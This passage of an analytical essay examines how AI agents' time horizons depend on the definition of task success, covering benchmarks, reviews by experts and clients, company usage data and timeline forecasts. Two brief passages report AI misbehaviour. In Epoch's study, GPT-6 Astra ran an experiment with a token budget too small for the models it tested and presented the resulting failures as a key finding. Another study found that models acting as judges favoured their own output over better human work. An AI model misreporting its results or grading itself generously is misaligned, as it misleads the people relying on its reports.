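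We can estimate how much Witkin's argument would change the trend. Suppose that specialists are no faster than METR's contractors on one-minute tasks but five times as fast on eight-hour tasks, with their advantage growing steadily on a logarithmic scale in between. A doubling time of seven months would then become about nine and a half months, which is substantially slower, but horizons would still grow exponentially.

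The limited evidence suggests that the error runs in the opposite direction. In METR's internal trial, contractors took 69, 81 and 93 minutes on three jobs that took maintainers five minutes each, and 113 minutes on a job that took a maintainer 20. The maintainers' relative advantage was therefore much larger on the shorter jobs. The pattern is similar on SWE-bench. METR's contractors took between 8 and 84 minutes on four tasks that annotators had estimated at under 15 minutes, but two to three hours on two tasks estimated at one to four hours, about as expected.

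If this pattern holds generally, using the times of people who know the project would widen the range of task lengths, and horizons would double faster. Kwa and colleagues tentatively use this to explain why horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench but every 143 days on METR's main suite with 2024 models. The evidence comes from about ten tasks, so it doesn't refute Witkin, but it does mean that better measurements of human times wouldn't necessarily slow the trend.

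### Training on what a program can grade

The gap between results on easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks could widen because of how developers train agents. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a task many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers can do this on a huge scale if marking costs almost nothing, but it becomes far too expensive if an expert has to spend an hour on each attempt. Models should therefore improve faster on work that a program can mark, unless what they learn carries over to everything else.

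Tasks that a program can grade are suitable for METR's suite, but the METR note points out that they can also become training tasks. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build gradable tasks that are more realistic than the ones AI companies train on, which is hard. *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR measures exactly what the companies focus on. A company could raise its models' measured horizons by training on similar machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, particularly when the suite had only 14 tasks in the most important range of lengths. The post doesn't accuse companies of doing this to look better on METR's chart, since they have commercial reasons to train on such tasks anyway.

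Kwa and colleagues think that this kind of training may explain why horizons have grown faster since 2024. But there is little evidence that it has widened the gap between tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are hard to check. Cleaner and messier tasks improved about equally until May 2025, and the LessWrong analysis found no clear advantage for tasks close to what models train on. Both results come from a suite in which a program can grade every task, so neither covers the most important comparison, which is with tasks that a program can't grade.

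Better automated judges could narrow the gap by making more kinds of work cheap to mark. Senior SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark from the AI data company Snorkel, gives an idea of how this might work. Its basic solve rate leaves out questions of style and design. Its "tasteful" solve rate adds an automated judge of taste and the design preferences in each task's rubric. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports both rates, and the last column of the table divides one by the other:

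| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest basic solve rate but the lowest tasteful solve rate, so passing ordinary tests does not guarantee good design, even on the same tasks. Fable 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by both measures, but the tasteful solve rate was the same fraction of the basic rate for both models.

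Developers could use a judge like this as a training reward, as METR suggested after its pilot, and an agent could consult it while working, much as a MirrorCode agent runs the visible tests. But if benchmarks use the same judges as training, they will miss the same faults, and the measured gap could close while clients still reject the work.

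## Experts, clients and workplaces judging finished work

In three studies, people judged the finished work instead of an automated judge of taste, and each study used a different standard.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Epoch AI's work tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | An expert finds it at least as good as a professional's version | A reasonable client would accept it | It meets what Epoch expects of an employee |
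| Material | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, 220 of them public | 240 freelance projects | 11 tasks in five kinds of work (October 2026) |
| High score | 83% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) | No task passed, though the best model averaged 82% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

The standards explain only part of these differences, because the work also differs.

### Work that experts prefer

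For OpenAI's GDPval, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned work from their own jobs into tasks and supplied their finished versions. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. The AI succeeds if other experts judge its version to be as good as or better than the professional's. When Patwardhan and colleagues published the benchmark in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in just under half of comparisons and GPT-5 in about 40%. In its launch announcements, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

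A score of 50% on this scale means roughly matching a professional, not having an even chance of doing the job. Two equally good professionals would each win or tie in (1 + T)/2 of comparisons, where T is the share of ties. Each would score 50% if there were no ties, and would need ties in 60% of comparisons to score 80%. A good professional could therefore have no 80% time horizon if the horizon were based on GDPval verdicts. By the same arithmetic, experts preferred GPT-5.4's work more often than the professional's, unless about two thirds of the comparisons were ties.

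Work that loses the comparison may still be usable. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts how bad GPT-5's losing work was, they most often rated it acceptable but subpar. A client might also reject both versions, so the preference standard can be looser or stricter than acceptance.

GDPval-AA, a newer version of the benchmark, compares models with each other and ranks them by Elo rating, the system used in chess. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed Claude Fable 5 as the leader in June, with a rating of 1932. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons, but the ratings don't show how often either model would match a professional, so we can't compare Fable 5's rating with GPT-5.4's 83%.

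### Work that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index uses complete freelance projects, each with the client's brief and input files. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the benchmark, the projects took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours, and were worth more than $144,000 in total.

The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety had measured a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, about twice that of Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5's rate corresponds to 38 of 240 projects, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 21%. Export controls had interrupted its evaluation earlier, after 218 projects, of which it had completed 35 (16.1%).

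Better models account for only some of the rise. The newest agents also had a critic, a second AI agent that opened the files and checked them against the brief. The first agent revised its work until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5, which costs more per token, and $50 for the other models. Using a critic doesn't break the benchmark's rules, since a freelancer may also ask a colleague for comments. But the score now measures work that has been through internal review, whereas METR's maintainers judged first drafts.

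GPT-5 scored 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, compared with about 40% on GDPval. The gap may not mean that clients are stricter than experts, because the Center for AI Safety also describes a pass on the Index as a win or tie against the freelancer's version, which is almost the same criterion as GDPval's. However, the Index's evaluators knew which version was the freelancer's, which may have made them harsher.

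The kind of work probably matters more. GDPval asks mostly for office documents, while the Remote Labor Index includes 3D models, animation and audio, which require graphical software that agents use badly. Scale AI, which helped to develop the index, found that 35.7% of the first round's failed submissions were incomplete or malformed, with truncated videos or empty folders. Almost any definition of a finished task would exclude these. Another 45.6% of the failures were below professional standard, and a more lenient client could have accepted some of them.

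These results can't give a time horizon, because the Center for AI Safety found that success on the index stays flat or rises slightly as human time increases. The models still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but in minutes they finish some digital art and coding jobs that would take a person hours.

Fitting METR's curve to such data could give almost any time horizon, depending on the slope assumed. If Fable 5 succeeds at 15.8% of projects that take 11.5 hours, its 50% horizon would be about 1.6 hours with a slope of 0.86 and about ten seconds with a slope of 0.2. With a slope of zero, it would have no horizon. The center reports the success rate instead.

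Working hours may also miss a kind of difficulty that prices reflect. Manus, the best agent in the first round, earned $1,720 from the equivalent of six projects, or about $290 each, while the average project paid about $600. This suggests that Manus did better on cheaper projects, though six successes are too few to establish a pattern.

### Work that meets an employee's standard

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that increasingly complex benchmarks are a fundamentally flawed way to predict automation, and cites GDPval as an example despite its realistic tasks. Its author, Anson Ho, tested AI more directly by giving it tasks from his own job at Epoch AI, and it failed all of them.

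In October 2026, the project expanded to six models and 11 tasks. Epoch AI lists five kinds of work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, received roughly the context a new employee would get, and attempted each task once without human help.

Epoch graded work by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra against a rubric of the requirements it would set for an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Each model met 65% of the requirements on average, but Hong, Burnham and Bye would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

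The unmet requirements were often the important ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader could award points for a working experiment, a clear chart and a tidy report even though the conclusion was wrong.

In the November round, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% with partial credit and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The all-or-nothing standard doesn't show this large difference between the two leading models, because all six models that Hong tested score zero under it.

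An average score of 82% and a pass rate of zero can easily describe the same work. Suppose that every task has the same number of requirements, and that an agent's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others. The agent passes a task only if it meets them all:

| Average score | Tasks passed, 10 requirements each | Tasks passed, 20 requirements each |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1% | 0.02% |
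| 82% | 14% | 2% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |

As agents get better at meeting each requirement, the pass rate hardly moves at first and then rises quickly. On tasks with 10 requirements, raising the success rate on each requirement from 65% to 82% adds 13 points to the pass rate, and raising it from 82% to 95% adds 46.

Real requirements aren't independent. If an agent completely misunderstands one brief but does everything right on the next, its pass rate will be higher than the table suggests. If every task has one requirement that no model can meet, the pass rate will stay at zero however well models do on the rest. Hong and colleagues warn that their scores may reflect the easier requirements. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. An average score of 82% therefore doesn't mean that automation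 is 82% complete or close to complete.

Calculating a time horizon from these scores requires choosing how much of the rubric a piece of work must satisfy to pass. An average piece of work from either leading model would pass at a threshold of 60%, but neither model would have a time horizon on these tasks if the threshold were 100%. The result also depends on whose work the models are compared with. In November, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data center, but not an employee's.

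The zero pass rate also comes from a selected set of tasks. Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If researchers remove tasks once models can do them, the pass rate on the remaining tasks can stay near zero while AI takes over more of the job.

EconoTimes' *Rox's Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* reports a similar gap between average scores and completion rates on a benchmark of 36 sales tasks from Rox, a software company with a commercial interest in the result. Most leading models averaged between 85% and 91% but fully completed only about 30% of tasks, and 10 of the 49 models never completed one. An agent with an 88% chance of meeting each of nine or ten independent requirements would also complete about 30% of tasks.

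### Research tasks at OpenAI

The three studies above gave every model the same tasks. Companies' usage records cover far more work, but users choose the tasks, and often nobody formally grades the result.

OpenAI has published two reports on how its researchers use agents. In the second, from November 2026, it estimated how often agents completed the research tasks that its staff gave them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these figures:

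| Time a human would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The 46% refers to tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in. The estimates in the November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), probably come from an AI judge like the one in the company's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026). In the September report, an AI agent acting as a classifier decided whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. The human times were also estimates.

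We can estimate a rough time horizon from the November figures by placing each group of tasks at the geometric mean of its range, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. METR's curve then gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. Two points always fit this curve exactly, so the calculation can't test whether it is the right curve.

A horizon of 2.2 hours is surprisingly short, since METR had already measured 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview in May. One possible reason is that OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the code. In that case, 2.2 hours of their time could correspond to 11 hours or more for METR's contractors, who took at least five times as long as maintainers. Stricter judgments of success and harder tasks may also contribute.

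The growth rate is no easier to interpret, because the tasks changed between March and October. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). OpenAI had already seen a notable increase in the use of agents to monitor runs. In a hypothetical case where monitoring rose from 20% to 60% of tasks and inference coding made up the rest, the average success rate would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers could produce a real shift of this kind as they learn which tasks to delegate.

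The measured time horizon also depends on whether human help counts as failure. OpenAI reported in September that, over the previous six months, someone had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An agent that completed every such task with that much help would complete fewer than half of them alone. Its 50% time horizon would therefore be below that range if help counted as failure, even though the same tasks would show no limit if help were allowed.

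Anthropic's internal measure allows more supervision. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, with a person supervising. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The 26% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46% because it is a share of all the work, while OpenAI's figure is a success rate on work that people had already decided to delegate.

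### Chat and developer use at Anthropic

Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 applied time horizons to ordinary use of Claude. It analysed samples of Claude.ai chats and of traffic through the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own programs. Claude itself estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the attempt had succeeded.

Through the API, success fell from about 60% on tasks under an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more. The fitted line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. In chats, success fell much more slowly, and Anthropic had to extrapolate to estimate a 50% horizon of about 19 hours.

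Anthropic suggests that the chat figure is higher because conversation breaks complex work into smaller steps and lets people correct the course after each reply. When a program sends a request through the API, often nobody is watching. The 3.5-hour API figure is therefore closer to what METR tries to measure, the work an agent can do alone. The 19-hour chat figure describes a person and a model working together, so the gap doesn't mean the model was five times more capable in chat.

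Both figures also depend heavily on the judge. If the API tasks of less than an hour typically take 30 minutes and those of five hours or more typically take seven hours, the slope is only about 0.23. With that slope, if Claude judged its own work too generously by five percentage points at 3.5 hours, the true horizon would be about an hour and a half. A ten-point difference in success would be enough to move the horizon from 3.5 hours to 19.

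Model judges may be too generous to AI work. Hong's November study found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A judge reading a transcript also can't see what happened afterwards. If someone copies a spreadsheet formula out of a chat, thanks Claude and discovers a week later that the formula was wrong, the transcript still looks like a success.

### Code that people merged

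Public code repositories record whether people accepted each piece of work. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* covers 33,596 pull requests, 71% of which were merged. They come from AIDev, a dataset of more than 930,000 pull requests by five coding agents, and are limited to projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. The data dates from 2025, so it can't show how often people merge the work of the newest models.

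The 71% is the share of submitted pull requests that were merged, so it excludes attempts that people discarded before submitting. For example, developers might give an agent 100 tasks, discard 45 obviously bad attempts, and submit the other 55 as pull requests. If 39 of those were merged, the merge rate would be 71%, but the agent would have succeeded on only 39% of the tasks. The 45 failures would not appear in the public record unless someone uploaded them.

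Using 71% as an acceptance share would also be a mistake, because that figure includes untested code, while METR's adjusted share of 57% covers only patches that passed the tests. For an agent with a slope of 0.86 and a tests-only horizon of 60 minutes, a 71% share would imply a stricter horizon of about 22 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for METR's 57%. The public dataset also lacks human task times, so it can't show whether merge rates fall on longer work.

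### Which way the records mislead

Most habits that shape these records make an agent's time horizon look longer than it would be if the agent worked alone on tasks it didn't choose, but some make it look shorter.

| What happens | Effect on the apparent horizon |
|---|---|
| People delegate only what they expect to work | Too long |
| People give newer models harder tasks | Grows too slowly |
| People split a job, and the record counts it as one long task | Too long |
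| People split a job, and the record counts each piece | Little evidence about long tasks |
| People correct the agent midway, and the result counts as a success | Too long |
| People accept work without checking it | Too long |
| People drop usable work because their plans changed | Too short |

Users can greatly raise the recorded success rate on long tasks by choosing which ones to delegate. An agent with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.86 would succeed at about 14% of eight-hour tasks. Agents tend to solve a given task every time or never, so experienced users can learn to recognise the tasks that suit them. If users delegated only a quarter of the eight-hour tasks, and that quarter included every one the agent could do, the recorded success rate would be 57% and the apparent horizon would be longer than eight hours. Nobody predicts an agent's success that accurately, but even partly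 accurate predictions flatten the curve of success rate against task length.

The same habit can hide progress. When a better model arrives, people give it work they would previously have kept for themselves, so the success rate may stay the same or fall. Anthropic notes that a more capable model may therefore not show a longer horizon in its usage data. OpenAI's researchers have been delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time, so the company's figures include some of this effect as well as the opposite effect of better choices.

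When someone splits a job into pieces for an agent, that person does part of the hard work. Suppose someone plans a ten-hour project and gives the agent ten separate one-hour pieces. If the record treats each piece as a task, it correctly shows that the agent can do one-hour tasks, but it gives little evidence about longer ones. If a judge reads the whole conversation and labels it a ten-hour success, the agent also gets credit for the person's planning.

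An agent's apparent time horizon gets longer when people fix its failed work or carelessly accept it, just as it does when tests accept bad work. If people fix half of the failed attempts, the success rate never falls below 50% at any task length, so the apparent horizon has no limit. If they instead accepted half of the failed attempts without noticing the faults, the success rate and horizon would be the same, but they would be left with bad work.

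How outcomes are recorded can affect the measured success rate as much as the work itself. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks have uncertain outcomes and the agent succeeded at 46% of the other 70. The success rate across all 100 would be 32% if the agent failed every uncertain task and 62% if it succeeded at all of them. People probably leave more evidence when they use a result than when they give up on it, so excluding uncertain tasks seems more likely to make the horizon too long than too short.

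A company could avoid most of these problems by drawing tasks at random from its backlog, before anyone considers whether an agent could do them. The agent would get one attempt at each, and someone who hadn't asked for the work would judge the result. Repeating the exercise with the same backlog would show whether the agents had improved or people had become better at choosing work for them.

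## What the choice of definition does to forecasts

A forecast based on time horizons needs three numbers: the current horizon, the horizon at which something important is expected to happen, and the time the horizon takes to double. A stricter completion criterion lowers the current horizon. Its effect on the doubling time is unknown, and the doubling time matters more than the current horizon in forecasts several years ahead.

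### The delay from a constant gap

Suppose the stricter horizon is always k times shorter than the tests-only horizon, and both double every D months. The stricter horizon then needs log₂(k) extra doublings, so it reaches any threshold later by

D · log₂(k)

The threshold itself isn't in the formula. A constant gap delays a one-day horizon and a one-year horizon equally.

*Time Horizon 1.1* gives three doubling times for time horizons. For the whole period since 2019, the doubling time is 196 days, or about 3.6-fold growth a year. This figure uses old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR didn't rerun on the enlarged suite. For models released since 2023, the doubling time is 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161), or about 7-fold growth a year. For models released since 2024, it is 89 days, or about 17-fold growth a year, and METR gives no interval.

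| Gap between the two horizons | Delay at 196 days per doubling | Delay at 131 days | Delay at 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 7-fold | 18 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| 10-fold | 21 months | 14 months | 10 months |
| 20-fold | 28 months | 19 months | 13 months |

A sevenfold gap is slightly larger than the typical reduction in METR's maintainer study. It would delay a forecasted date by 8 to 18 months.

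METR made the same argument when it introduced the measure, saying that a tenfold error in the horizons would change the arrival dates by only around two years. That is correct for a doubling time of seven months, and the change would be smaller at the faster recent rates. Kwa and colleagues concluded that even with such an error, agents would be doing a large fraction of software tasks that take people days or weeks within a decade.

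In the reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about 26 times shorter on tasks picked at random than on tasks of average difficulty. With his doubling time of 4.3 months, the formula gives a delay of 20 months. His full statistical model, assuming steady exponential growth, gives the same delay, with an 80% horizon of one month arriving in February 2029 for average tasks and October 2030 for randomly picked ones.

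The choice among METR's doubling times can matter as much as the choice of criterion. In January 2026, Cotra used the long-run trend to forecast the best 50% horizon at the end of the year. The trend implied a little under 20 hours, which she raised to 24 in case growth had sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she concluded that her forecast was much too conservative. If we start from Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025 and has a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, the three doubling times give about 22, 45 and 122 hours for the end of 2026, so the highest forecast is over five times the lowest after little more than a year.

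### When the gap widens or narrows

A different doubling time has a larger effect because it shifts the forecast date further with every doubling. The example below uses a hypothetical threshold of 167 hours, roughly a working month. Its starting points are Claude Sonnet 4.5's two horizons on SWE-bench Verified, but its doubling times are invented.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Time to reach 167 hours |
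|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes (tests) | 4 months | 31 months |
| 8 minutes (maintainers) | 3 months | 31 months |
| 8 minutes (maintainers) | 4 months | 41 months |
| 8 minutes (maintainers) | 6 months | 62 months |

If both horizons double every four months, the stricter criterion moves the forecast date less than a year later. If the stricter horizon takes six months to double, the delay is 31 months, and only about a third of it comes from the lower starting point. The rest comes from slower growth, and it increases for more distant thresholds. For a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, slower growth would add 28 months instead of 21, while the lower starting point would still add about 11.

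These doubling times are easier to judge by how they change the ratio of the tests-only horizon to the stricter one. If the tests-only horizon doubles every four months and the stricter horizon every six, the ratio doubles every year. If the stricter horizon instead doubles every three months, the ratio halves every year, and the sixfold difference disappears by the time both horizons reach a month.

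Nobody can currently tell these cases apart, because METR's wide interval for the difference in doubling time includes all of them, as well as much slower growth. In the earlier example, where the stricter horizon is capped at about four hours, that horizon would never reach a month.

### How forecasting models use the horizon

In the METR note on the limitations of time horizons, Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, writes that the paper's most important results were the growth rate and the date when the trend reaches 167 working hours. With one doubling every six to seven months, that date is in 2030. He considers the horizon of any particular model much less important.

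Other forecasters try to predict when AI will do a whole job, so they also have to decide what time horizon the job requires. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, part of a widely read 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, estimated what time horizon and reliability on METR's tasks a "superhuman coder" would need, and then when AI would reach both.

The AI Futures Project's later forecast, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), also starts from METR's chart. It extends the trend to the horizon at which an AI could replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff, a milestone the group calls the Automated Coder. It adjusts the trend for slower growth in computing power, for AI speeding up AI research, and for doublings that may get easier or harder. Running the model many times with different parameter values gives a range of dates. The group's earlier model gave a median of 2027 to 2028 for the superhuman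 coder, and the new one gives 2032. Most of the change came from a better account of how AI speeds up research, rather than from new evidence.

The required horizon is a guess, and it has to account for the whole difference between METR's tasks and real work. Replacing a coding staff means producing code that the project can use, while METR's horizon counts work that passes automatic scoring. A forecaster who thinks this difference is large can set the required horizon very high. Moss uses 125 working years as an example, which is 1,500 times one month. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, raising the requirement from one month to that level adds almost four years to the forecast, far more than the maintainers' sixfold reduction would. If the requirement is already this high for that reason, also lowering the current horizon for failed reviews would count the same problem twice.

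The meaning of such long horizons is unsettled. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets ordinary feedback from a manager, or only a person who works completely alone. He says there is no right answer, because METR's suite had no tasks that involve going back and forth with a human. The two readings imply different completion criteria for a three-year project.

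#### Growth that speeds up

The AI Futures Project expects the horizon to grow faster than exponentially at some point. It argues that AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, and their horizon will then be infinite, which a trend with a constant doubling time can never reach.

The case for faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons depends on the definition of success. If success means doing at least as well as people usually do, an agent exactly as good as people at everything has an infinite horizon. But the same agent has a finite horizon if success means that a reviewer accepts the finished project, and reviewers would reject more than half of people's own ten-year projects. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the case depends on how one interprets horizons, and its model also lets users choose exponential or slower growth.

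A small, steady change in the doubling time changes the forecast a lot. The next table uses the same hypothetical as before, with a first doubling that takes four months.

| Each doubling takes | From 50 minutes to 167 hours | From 8 minutes to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 22 months | 26 months |
| The same time | 31 months | 41 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 43 months | 67 months |

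The stricter criterion delays the forecast date by four months if each doubling takes less time than the last, and by two years if each takes more. In the first case, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting point.

The AI Futures Model has a parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", for how the difficulty of successive time-horizon doublings changes. According to Kwa, changing it alone can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. No plausible constant gap between the time horizons measured by tests and by reviewers would move the date that far, since even a hundredfold gap would take less than four years to make up at the long-run rate of growth.

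The existing data can't determine this parameter. Moss fitted four growth curves to METR's results, and they described the past about equally well. Their dates for a 50% horizon are very different:

| Growth curve | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic (steadily accelerating) | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 to Mar 2032) |
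| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

He warns that these intervals are too narrow because he treats the human task times as known exactly. He also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. The data barely changed his initial assumption about that date, so they contain almost no information about it.

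A METR researcher replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of these curves probably wouldn't fit the early years. Moss then repeated the analysis with all the models and again found little difference in how well the curves fit.

#### A forecast without time horizons

Kwa's response was to leave the horizon out. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes his model, which has 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33. He thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to show how growth will accelerate. His model instead predicts f, the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can automate:

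f = σ(v · log(CS/E))

C is the available computing power and S is the efficiency of the software, so their product, CS, is the "effective compute". E is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of the tasks, and v determines how quickly the automated share, f, rises with effective compute. Automation also speeds up research, which raises S. If people have to do all the remaining tasks and all other work has to wait for them, research labour becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive. Kwa assumes that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which implies a speed-up of 1.33 to 2 times. The model's median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

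A forecast that doesn't use time horizons still depends on a completion criterion, because somebody has to decide when a task counts as automated. A rough calculation shows how much that decision matters. Kwa assumes that efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. If we hold that rate constant and use the middle of his range for 1/v, automation takes about 5.1 years to rise from 50% to 99%, and 6.3 years to rise from 25% to 99%. An evaluator who counted 25% of tasks as automated in January 2026, instead of 50%, would therefore forecast 99% automation about 14 months later.

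The speed of automation matters more here too. Starting from 50%, the two ends of Kwa's range for 1/v give 2.7 and 7.5 years. His sensitivity analysis, which includes the feedback from automation, also found 1/v to be one of the two parameters that changed the date most. One of his suggested methods for estimating v uses time horizons, corrected for the difference between benchmarks and real work, so the problem he removed could easily come back.

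Kwa says he built the model in about 15 hours and doesn't put much weight on the exact date. He is more confident that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

### Is the growth rate more reliable than the level?

METR defends its chart by arguing that errors in the level of the time horizons have little effect on forecasts and that the growth rate is well measured. The evidence on human task times and on messier tasks mostly supports this, so a forecaster who doubts every individual horizon can still use the growth rate.

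*How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's method almost builds in a steady trend. METR fits a logistic curve and adds models only when it expects them to push the frontier, so each new model that solves one more task seems to continue the trend. This is partly right about the size of the steps, because the tasks are spread over a logarithmic scale. But the method doesn't determine when the next step comes. If developers had needed three years to build a model that solved the next few tasks, the chart would have shown a much slower trend.

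A more serious problem is that METR measured the growth rate on work that a program can score. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of growth curve on four measures of AI ability, by fitting each curve to earlier models and predicting later ones. Three of the measures, including METR's horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines described the trend best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Progress was two to three times as fast for the reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI couldn't give a precise rate. All three measures mostly test programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and Epoch AI warns that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

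The fast rate may also be temporary. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) attributes it to developers rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which can't keep growing so fast once it takes up a sizable share of their computing budget. The post predicted that doubling times would start to lengthen in 2026 or 2027, from about 3.5 months towards seven. One reader noticed that 80% horizons had already returned to roughly their earlier growth rate after o3, while 50% horizons kept growing fast. That comparison used 80% horizons from before METR corrected its curve fitting, but it suggests that the growth rate also depends on how success is defined.

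In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes the strongest claim of this kind. He compares horizons at 80% success on real work inside OpenAI and Google with horizons that he and others infer from benchmark scores. For the same models, the benchmark figures are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. The AI 2027 scenario's figures are more than 110 times those measured on real work. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict, so the gap is widening.

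The 33-fold gap matters less for forecasts than it first appears to. OpenAI's task times may be how long the tasks take people who know its code. If so, dividing the gap by the 5- to 18-fold difference between METR's contractors and maintainers would reduce it to roughly two- to sevenfold, similar to the gap in METR's maintainer study. Even the full gap, if it stayed constant, would delay a forecast by only 22 months with time horizons doubling every 131 days.

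Naam's claim about growth is the one that threatens the forecasts, and it depends on the success rate he chose. The four OpenAI success rates behind the 50% horizons calculated earlier also imply 80% horizons:

| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

The same four percentages support METR's growth rate at a 50% success threshold and Naam's slow growth at 80%. The 80% horizons are far below the shortest tasks in the data, so they are extrapolations and could easily be wrong. OpenAI's researchers also gave the agents different work in October. But if agents have become much better at long tasks and only slightly more dependable on short ones, forecasts of when agents will sometimes be able to do a task will give much earlier dates than forecasts of when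 people will be able to leave it to them.

For many jobs, the second forecast is the relevant one. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates above 98%, because mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to notice. He also points out that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to fix.

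### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, is its most direct evidence on whether growth is speeding up. A small team examined Anthropic's internal data on its models, computing power and staff. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the work took 11 weeks and included interviews with about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively estimated that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

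The factor of two is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, but outsiders can't judge how much it should add to the published case.

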